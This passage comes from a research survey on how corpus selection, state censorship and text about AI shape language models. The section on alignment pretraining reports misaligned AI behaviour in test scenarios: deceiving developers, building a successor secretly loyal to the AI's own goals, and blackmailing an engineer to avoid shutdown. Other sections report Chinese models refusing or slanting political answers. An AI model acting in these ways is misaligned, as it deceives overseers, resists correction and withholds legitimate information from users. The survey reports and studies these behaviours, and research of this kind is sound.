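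*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) was an early study of how censorship affects language software. China's government has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, after years of intermittent blocks. The main substitute is Baidu Baike, which had 16 million entries by 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its editors must register their real names, and their edits are reviewed before they appear. Only government media count as sources on sensitive subjects such as national leaders. Baidu Baike has no entry on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, and when Yang and Roberts tried to create one on the "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error.

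The two encyclopedias make a useful natural experiment because they share a language and a genre, and developers have used both as training text. But besides censorship, they also differ in size, rules and probably editors. The blocks have also damaged Wikipedia itself. After a block in 2005, even users outside mainland China contributed less, because they had lost much of their audience. Yang and Roberts regard Chinese Wikipedia as the closest thing available to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of censorship.

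They compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Another team had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. For a word t, such as "democracy", Yang and Roberts calculated

s(t) = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words.

They did this with two sets of positive and negative words. One set came from themes in Chinese propaganda and contrasted words for stability and prosperity with words for chaos and decline. The other was a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable terms. The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations, where a negative number means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia.

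| Subject | Stability versus chaos | General good versus bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences are in the direction that censorship and propaganda would produce. For freedom and collective action, however, the difference appears only with the propaganda words. Baidu Baike links these ideas more closely to chaos but does not describe them more negatively overall.

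The results for people the party denounces may be contradictory because text about them was deleted. Of the 18 dissidents and activists in the study, two thirds had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. With so little text about a person, an embedding can't capture a clear attitude towards them.

Yang and Roberts then tested whether the embeddings affected a practical task. They trained three kinds of classifier to label the sentiment of news headlines, using the same roughly 5,000 labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. They tested the classifiers on more than 12,000 headlines about the sensitive subjects. The best kind was 82.8% accurate with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so an accuracy test would not have revealed a problem.

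The errors went in different directions, though. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, all three classifiers rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. One classifier labelled "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative, while its Wikipedia version and the human labellers called it positive. But even in this simple system, a skew in the embeddings didn't always reach the output. The classifiers showed little clear effect for the Communist Party, although it had the largest difference in the table.

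### State media in a web corpus

Language models learn from far more than one encyclopedia, so an official version of events might have little influence among so much other text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much official text appears in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. They searched it for long stretches of wording shared with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

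About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that matches to state media text outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because it includes copies of state media text anywhere on the web but only those Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied text from both, state media matches outnumbered Wikipedia matches by 12 to 1.

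Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching text. CulturaX's builders had also removed duplicates, but this evidently left many partial copies. State outlets often have no paywall, while many independent publishers are blocking AI crawlers.

Waight and colleagues also tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Their training data therefore probably included state media text.

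### What state media does to a model's answers

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. They trained one on scripted news, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar topics, and the third on ordinary web text, excluding documents that matched state media. They then gave all three the same post-training in English.

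After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's on almost 80% of 144 questions about China. Training on the other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less often. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the final version trained on ordinary web text answered that it was, while the version trained on scripted news answered that it was not and called China a democracy.

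This is good causal evidence that state media can change a model's political answers, since the three versions differed only in the added text. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model, because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to offset the new articles and was trained on them last, which probably gave them more influence. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The experiment also added approved text without restoring any censored text, so it can't show how deleting text affects a model.

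The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese and other languages that share characters with it. If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each prompt was in. On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

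With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The larger model in each pair was more affected, unlike with the bananas in books, where larger models moved away from the skew. The same pattern appeared in questions that real users asked about Xi or the party. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers replicated the result with the newest models available when the paper came out.

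People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, which could explain the language gap without censorship. The third version of Llama 2 suggests that this matters, since ordinary Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable. But several of the commercial models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which national pride can't easily explain.

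Waight and colleagues also looked for the pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English answers were slightly more so. This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. The correlation held when the researchers used other measures of press freedom and replaced English with Spanish or Chinese.

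### Models from China and elsewhere

Comparisons between Chinese and foreign models find larger differences, but these differences reflect regulation as well as the training text. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and developers must pass a security assessment before offering many services to the public.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked four Chinese models and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave completely wrong answers more often, up to 22% of the time for DeepSeek compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model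 described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Asking in English instead of Chinese lowered the refusal rates, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or general caution can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu suspect that regulation contributes to the gap, but their study is observational. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which fits their suspicion, although its academic origins may also explain its openness.

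Chinese models vary so much that their origin doesn't reliably predict whether they censor. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested 46 models on 32 sensitive questions about China. Each was paired with a similar question about the West, so a question about the Tiananmen crackdown was matched with one about the Kent State shootings. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four censored the questions about China over 20 percentage points more often than the questions about the West, and one of these was Amazon's Nova. Kimi K2 appeared to have a gap of 88 points in a first round with eight pairs of questions, but the gap fell to 9 points with all 32.

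### Telling missing knowledge from a learned refusal

A model may fail to answer a question about Tiananmen because its training text lacked the facts, because post-training taught it to avoid the subject, or because the company's separate filter blocked its answer. Running a downloaded copy of an open model bypasses that filter. The other two causes are harder to tell apart, especially when the model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing.

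Repeating or rephrasing a question can show whether a model has the knowledge to answer it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) collected 90 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor. Qwen3 models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. A model can't reliably produce specific names and events that it has never learned, so the corpus must have contained at least some of the facts. Consistent failure would be weaker evidence that the facts were missing, because thorough post-training could also cause it.

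Another test is to switch languages. Frank found that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, gave detailed answers to all 32 English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. Its English answers show that it had learned about these events. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also refused none in English and 3 in Chinese, so a gap of this size isn't specific to models from China. A difference between languages can also come from pretraining, if the facts appear mostly in English text and the model doesn't connect them to a question in Chinese.

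Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of missing facts by asking models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. They wrote 216 requests in sets of three that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the requests set in China. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because a model that can help with a petition in Washington has learned enough to help with one in Beijing.

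The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the cause was pro-government. Deletions on Chinese social media follow a similar pattern. The models also refused some requests for plain criticism, although they could tell these apart from requests to organise when asked to classify them. Liu and colleagues can't say which stage of training is responsible. Their broader comparison of Chinese and American models was also inconclusive. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two permissive American models.

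Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is a more direct way to find which stage of training shaped its answers. If the base model accurately continues a sentence about the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 and the assistant refuses to discuss it, post-training is the likely cause. If both repeat the Chinese government's account, they probably learned it from the training corpus. Researchers have to phrase the test as text for the base model to continue.

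*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match a post-trained model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for subjects on which the two still differ. For Qwen2.5, subjects that are politically sensitive in China stood out by 4.3 to 5.0 standard deviations, depending on the measure, while a similar comparison with Llama 2 found no such spike. This suggests that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects, but not that anyone intended the change. The result for DeepSeek was much weaker, at 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations.

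All these tests can miss censorship if they count only refusals. In Frank's tests in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16. But on a scale from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda, the answers they did give averaged 4.83 for the older model and 5.00 for the newer one. Another AI model assigned these scores, and Frank found that AI judges report political evasion two to three times as often as people do. Still, the newer model's answers were clearly not neutral.

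Such slanted answers are also harder to trace to a cause than refusals, because both state media in the corpus and post-training can produce them. When Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. GPT-4o's answers in Chinese also lean towards China's government, so the corpus may explain part of DeepSeek's slant, but the difference between the two models must come from something they don't share.

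### Data filters as a tool for censors

A developer can also censor a model before pretraining by removing text from its corpus. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods researchers develop to make models safe are equally useful to censors. A keyword filter works the same way whether its list contains obscenities or the names of dissidents. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling lists of sensitive keywords. The party newspaper People's Daily has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training.

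Filtering before pretraining is expensive to change, because the developer has to train the model again. But it can suppress facts more thoroughly than post-training, since a model can't state a fact it never learned unless someone supplies it later. Chinese developers seem to use both. The regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. Casademunt and colleagues sometimes got correct answers from Qwen3, which suggests that filtering had not removed the facts.

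Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate the danger, since governments can ban foreign models and democracies have laws against some kinds of manipulation. They reply that such laws need enforcement and that many countries don't have them. They call for developers to disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and for enough competition that no single company or country decides what models say. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can also do serious harm.

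Developers can't avoid selecting text, because keeping everything would preserve the selection that censors have already made. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) defends filtering Russian state propaganda on these grounds. Russian law effectively criminalises public statements about LGBT rights that depart from the state's position, so Russian web text on the subject mostly reflects one permitted view. The paper attributes this to the suppression of other views rather than to a consensus in society.

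Such a filter can reduce the excess of approved text but can't restore what people deleted or never dared to write. If it removes most of the Russian text on a subject, the model may know little about how Russians discuss it. The model may also become worse at recognising propaganda, just as models trained on filtered text became worse at recognising toxicity. Somebody also has to decide what counts as propaganda. The paper points to decisions by Latvia's media regulator, a public authority that itself restricts access to websites.

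Filtering out copies of a single government's articles can leave other accounts of the same events in the corpus, but filtering out every page that mentions June 4th leaves none. Yang and Roberts doubt that anyone can define an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance. The only unbiased corpus they can imagine is one that doesn't exclude ideas in advance, and they note that missing views are hard to identify afterwards.

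Repeated official text is easier to find. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state media articles in many languages. Developers could search their corpora for copies of these articles before deciding what to remove.

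## Text about AI, and the values that last through later training

State media articles changed what Llama 2 wrote about China's government. Text about AI could affect a model more directly, because developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant, and its training text is full of descriptions of how AIs behave. Many of these describe AIs that deceive people or seize power. Reporting bias is probably part of the reason, since an AI that does what its owner asks makes a less interesting film, and safety researchers write mainly about what could go wrong. Some researchers therefore worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions because its training text describes AIs that do so.

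The causal evidence for this is better than for most of the effects in earlier sections, because researchers have pretrained models with and without the text in question. They found that adding accounts of good behaviour changed a model's answers far more than removing text about AI did. It is less clear whether such changes survive the training that commercial models go through, or affect anything beyond answers to test questions.

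### Pretraining with and without text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes four main models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Researchers trained every model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a late stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens that included longer and better documents. One model was trained on the ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed documents about AI and documents that portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents.

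The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which language models had written as news articles, research papers, stories and so on. In one set, an AI in a high-stakes situation takes a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, and in the other set it takes the aligned action.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

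The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt described it as an AI. Guessing would give 50%. The last row shows an additional model that combined the filter with the good examples.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Covered questions, base model | Covered questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, base model | Held-out questions, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
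| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary plus bad examples | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary plus good examples | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Filtered plus good examples | 4.2% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

All the models had the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the differences from pretraining remained. A prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the rates of misaligned choices on the covered questions, but the model pretrained with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often (9.3% of the time) than the model pretrained with ordinary text (33.5%).

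This was a fairly easy test of persistence. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. Post-training barely changed the ordinary model's rate, so it put little pressure on what the models had learned earlier. Training against these behaviours might remove more of the difference.

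### Why adding text did more than removing it

Filtering alone lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the covered questions and 18 on the held-out ones. But adding good examples lowered the two rates by about 35 and 34 points, and once those examples were in the corpus, filtering lowered them by only a further 5 and 2 points. After post-training, the extra gain from filtering was less than 2 points on either set. With no description of the model in the prompt, the filtered version did slightly worse on the covered questions (15.6% compared with 13.2%).

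Part of the explanation may be that people have written so few accounts of AIs behaving well under pressure. The researchers, who labelled 529 documents by hand to develop their filter, describe natural positive examples as rare. Suppose a corpus has 80 accounts of bad AIs and 20 of good ones. A filter that removes nine tenths of both leaves 8 and 2, so bad accounts still outnumber good ones 4 to 1. Adding 500 good accounts to the original corpus lowers the bad share to 13%.

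The real filter was designed to catch every negative account of AI, but it also removed most neutral writing about AI. The model trained on the filtered text therefore had little information about what an AI does in a difficult situation. Its answers on personality tests were closer to chance than the other models', which fits this explanation.

In many of the good examples, the AI considers the misaligned action, sees why it would be useful and rejects it for stated reasons. The researchers relate this to earlier work in which some toxic text in the corpus helped models learn what to avoid.

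A less encouraging explanation is that the documents resemble the test. The held-out questions rule out simple memorisation of answers, but they have the same two-option format and cover similar risks. The researchers also tried two collections of positive fiction, one of which rewrote public domain stories such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a loyal AI companion. Both worked much less well, and the researchers suggest that fiction spends too many words on plot and scenery. Another possibility is that general goodwill towards AI in a corpus matters less than explicit descriptions of what an AI does in situations like those in the test.

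Removing text therefore worked less well here than adding it. As with propaganda filters, deleting text can't supply what people never wrote. But the average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added the good examples throughout training, and to 47% when they added them only near the end. They did only one training run per corpus, so some of that drop could be chance.

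### Whether existing text about AI is to blame

Only the comparison between the ordinary and filtered models tests the effect of text that people had already written. Removing a large block of text changed the answers, but the comparison doesn't show that stories about dangerous AIs were responsible. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the filter's most common triggers, and it also caught documents about software, biology and military matters.

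The 14-point gap may also partly reflect how the models chose between options. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text was the most prone to favour one position, so its 44.7% may overstate how much it preferred misaligned actions.

The results for the bad examples fit the theory even less well. Adding them throughout training raised the base model's rate by only 6 points on the covered questions and had no real effect on the held-out ones. After post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help post-training suppress it, but they can't explain why the rate had already fallen sharply during midtraining.

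When they added bad examples only at the very end of base-model training, the result was much closer to the theory's prediction. The rate rose to 73.5% and was still 47.5% after post-training, even though this model had less than a tenth as many tokens of bad examples. Text that a model processes late seems to have more influence. But ordinary stories about rogue AIs are spread throughout pretraining, so the first experiment, in which the extra bad text ended up doing no harm, is probably more realistic.

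### Replications in larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and gave a third copy neither. All three then had further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

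On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences and much better behaviour overall. That order did not hold on the other tests. On five of seven tests of chat behaviour, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents got similar scores. The model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario but worse on a test of concern for human wellbeing. On tests where the models acted as agents and could cheat or secretly break rules, their average scores did not differ significantly.

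On every chat test, both models trained on extra documents did at least as well as the one trained without them. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may help a model whatever the AI in the story does. That would explain why bad examples sometimes helped, but it is a different effect from a model imitating the AIs in its corpus. The experiment covered only one set of documents, added late in training, so it does not rule out stronger effects from other text. It also did not test filtering.

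Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used texts about the company's constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one test scenario, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

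The Anthropic documents explain the reasons for good behaviour in more depth. Anthropic's later training also encouraged that behaviour, while OpenAI's models had no safety training. Either difference could explain Anthropic's better result, but the companies also used different models and tests.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which supports the first part of this explanation. The part about science fiction is still a hypothesis, because they did not train a model on data without science fiction, and good stories could improve a model's behaviour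 even if bad stories had not caused the problem.

In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which spec their documents had discussed, so the documents must have changed what the models learned from fine-tuning.

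*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay, warns that very capable models might recognise synthetic documents as fabricated, because nothing else in the corpus refers to them, and come to distrust the developers who made them. A model that can correct for text missing from its corpus might also discount text added on purpose. The essay describes its warning as speculation, and a commenter replied that there seems to be no empirical evidence for it, citing a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a source had little effect on how well models absorbed synthetic documents. But that study used about 20 million tokens, compared with billions in *Alignment Pretraining*. Both sides supported telling models what the documents are for.

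### How later training wears values down

Whether a value lasts seems to depend on what the later training is about. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) gave models compassion for animals during midtraining, then trained them either to be helpful or to write code. Helpfulness training weakened the compassion, while coding training preserved it. The result held across two datasets and two training methods. A model that loses a value in post-training may therefore still have learned it well from its corpus.

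How much a model's values change also depends on the stage of post-training. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on subjects such as abortion through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then through preference training, which rewards the better of two answers. The stances hardly changed during preference training with any of the three methods tested. Preference training may therefore fail to correct a skew left by earlier stages, at least with the popular datasets in that study.

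### Values inherited by reward models

Many developers do preference training with a reward model, which they usually make by further training a language model on human comparisons. This is a second way for pretraining to influence an assistant, because the model that scores its answers also learned from a corpus.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about good things and half about bad ones. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The researchers then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such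 as "love" and "friends").

For the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

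Differences in preference data can't explain the whole pattern. One developer used the same data to train a reward model on each base, but the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues also found the difference before any post-training, in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns.

To compare the models across their shared vocabulary, they used a result from the theory of preference training. If a developer adjusts a base model to earn a higher reward r without moving too far from its original behaviour, the ideal new probability of an answer is proportional to

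base probability × exp(β × r),

where β controls how strongly the reward counts. Working backwards, the difference between two models' log probabilities gives the reward that would turn one model into the other. Very rare tokens can produce enormous differences, however, so the researchers weighted each difference by the token's average probability:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p).

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a token 50% and Llama gives it 20%, the score is about −0.32. If Gemma gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the ratio is 1,000 but the score is about 0.0000035.

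For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest, except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of post-trained models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 human comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even with that much data, reward models from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserves more of the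 base model.

This is strong evidence that reward models inherit preferences from the models they are built on. It doesn't show that selection in the corpus created those preferences, because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than which documents survived their filters. Closing the gap also means only that the two reward models agree. The study has no human ranking to show whether "Love" or "Freedom" should come first.

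### Political and moral structure before and after post-training

Post-training can also change what a model writes without removing the underlying tendency. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used 84 sentence openings to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the organisation's own voice, while the post-trained model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

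Tam had earlier trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones using the post-trained model's activations. The probe separated the two well (AUROC of 0.935). When Tam applied it to the 84 openings, the scores varied less than a third as much after post-training as before.

Tam also altered the activations while the models were writing. When pushed towards a feature linked to attacks on President Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the post-trained model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the model's partisan structure from its output without deleting it. In the earlier work, pushing the post-trained model along the probe's whole partisan direction reversed its stances, which supports the claim that the structure remains.

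The evidence about the base model is weaker. The probe was trained on the post-trained version's activations, so its scores for the base model may not measure partisanship, as Tam acknowledges. Tam also points out that each push moved both models' scores by the same amount, but this would happen with any model, because each push adds a fixed quantity to the activations.

The probe can mislead about political position even for the post-trained model. The model's text was neutral, but its average score was on the Republican side. About two thirds of that score was a constant that came from the collection of tweets. The feature that contributed most to the rest responded to formal, numbered lists, a style that happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

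A broader study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), found moral distinctions in base models too. It examined seven pairs of base and post-trained models from four families, using a theory that divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguished moral scenarios from breaches of mere convention, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

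All five directions separated the posts to some extent in all seven base models, so these distinctions must come from pretraining. The separation was often modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 on a standardised scale. Developers' choices in post-training then affected how prominent each foundation was. Post-training strengthened care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

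A model can distinguish loyalty from care without valuing either, just as a historian can recognise propaganda without believing it. Yu and colleagues also pushed activations along each direction, which changed questionnaire answers roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This shows that the directions can influence answers, but not how much they influence an unsteered model or whether a change on a questionnaire would carry over to decisions.

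Internal measurements are most useful for finding tendencies that ordinary prompts don't reveal but an unusual prompt or further training might bring back. To find out what a model will do, researchers still have to test its behaviour, preferably without altering its activations.

### Whose opinions a model expresses

Older research compares how models and groups of people answer opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used American polls and found large mismatches between models' answers and those of many demographic groups. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used international surveys and found that models' default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

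More recently, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) put models through five post-training paths and scored their agreement with human groups. This comparison can separate the effects of the paths, and the researchers repeated each path with additional random seeds to check for chance differences. But they did not score the base models, so the results can't show how much of any mismatch existed before post-training.

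A mismatch between a model's answers and a group's poll answers is not enough to show that the group's writing is missing from the corpus. The corpus could contain plenty of that writing, and post-training could have favoured other opinions. The people in the group who publish online may also differ from those who answer polls, even if every page they write survives.

The way researchers turn answers into percentages can also create a mismatch, even when nothing is missing from the corpus. Suppose that 60% of a group agrees with a statement and a model has learned that percentage exactly. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it will agree 100% of the time, 40 points more than the group.

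Question format also matters. Many studies have found that models lean left on political questionnaires, but Tam points out that these usually force a model to agree or disagree. When Llama 3.1 8B could finish a sentence freely, it gave several points of view. Tam suggests that the reported lean may partly come from a format that leaves no room for a balanced answer. A forced answer still matters if someone uses the model to make a yes-or-no decision, but it is poor evidence about which texts the model learned from.

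## Methods for estimating and correcting the bias

No single method can determine whether missing text or something else caused a gap between a model's answers and a population's. Most of the methods below estimate what a corpus lacks, which requires few resources compared with the training experiments needed to show that the missing text changed a model.

### Comparing the corpus with a fuller record

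The most direct method is to find a list of cases compiled before the selection and check which of them got through. This gives the survival rate of each kind of text, from which the survival ratio can be calculated. Examples include the list of funded experiments used to count missing null results and the version of C4 made without its blocklist.

*On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (Gupta and MacAvaney, 2022) measures the bias in a popular collection of search queries that researchers use to train and test search systems. For each query, assessors looked at the top ten passages that one system found and marked those that answered it. The collection's main task left out queries with no marked passages, removing 38% of the training queries and 45% of those in the development set, which researchers use for testing. A related task kept the discarded queries, so Gupta and MacAvaney could count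 them. In the development set, 71.8% of queries about a location survived, compared with 52.8% of queries for a number, a survival ratio of 1.36.

They also checked whether the discarded queries should have been kept. Of 150 that they read, only 4 were badly formed. They then took 50 well-formed queries that the assessors had correctly marked as unanswered. For 35 of these, at least one of four other search methods found an answer. Most of the queries were therefore discarded because the original search was weak, not because they had no answer.

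This method fails if the fuller record is itself a biased selection. Historians have estimated what share of medieval manuscripts survive by checking which books listed in old library catalogues still exist. For the Holy Roman Empire, this gives a survival rate of about 7% for ordinary manuscripts and 20% for expensive ones. But Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forgotten Books* that the catalogues come from a few well-protected libraries and often omit cheaper books. If the omitted books were also the most likely to disappear, the true survival rate is lower. A register of company closures has the same flaw if it omits businesses that never registered.

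### Estimating how many kinds left no trace

Kestemont and colleagues wanted to know how many medieval tales of knights and heroes have been lost completely, with no surviving copy. Nobody has a list of these tales, so they used a method from ecology called Chao1, which estimates the number of unseen species from the number that are rarely seen. Each tale counts as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. If f1 tales survive in exactly one manuscript and f2 in exactly two, then

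missing tales ≈ f1² / (2 × f2).

If manuscripts survive independently and every tale has the same expected number of surviving manuscripts, λ, then the numbers of tales with zero, one and two surviving manuscripts are in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2, and the formula recovers the first number from the other two. If some tales were much rarer than others, more tales are missing than the formula estimates. Chao1 therefore gives a lower bound on the number of missing tales and an upper bound on the survival rate.

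The table gives the results for four of the study's six languages and for all six together. The numbers of missing tales follow from the published counts.

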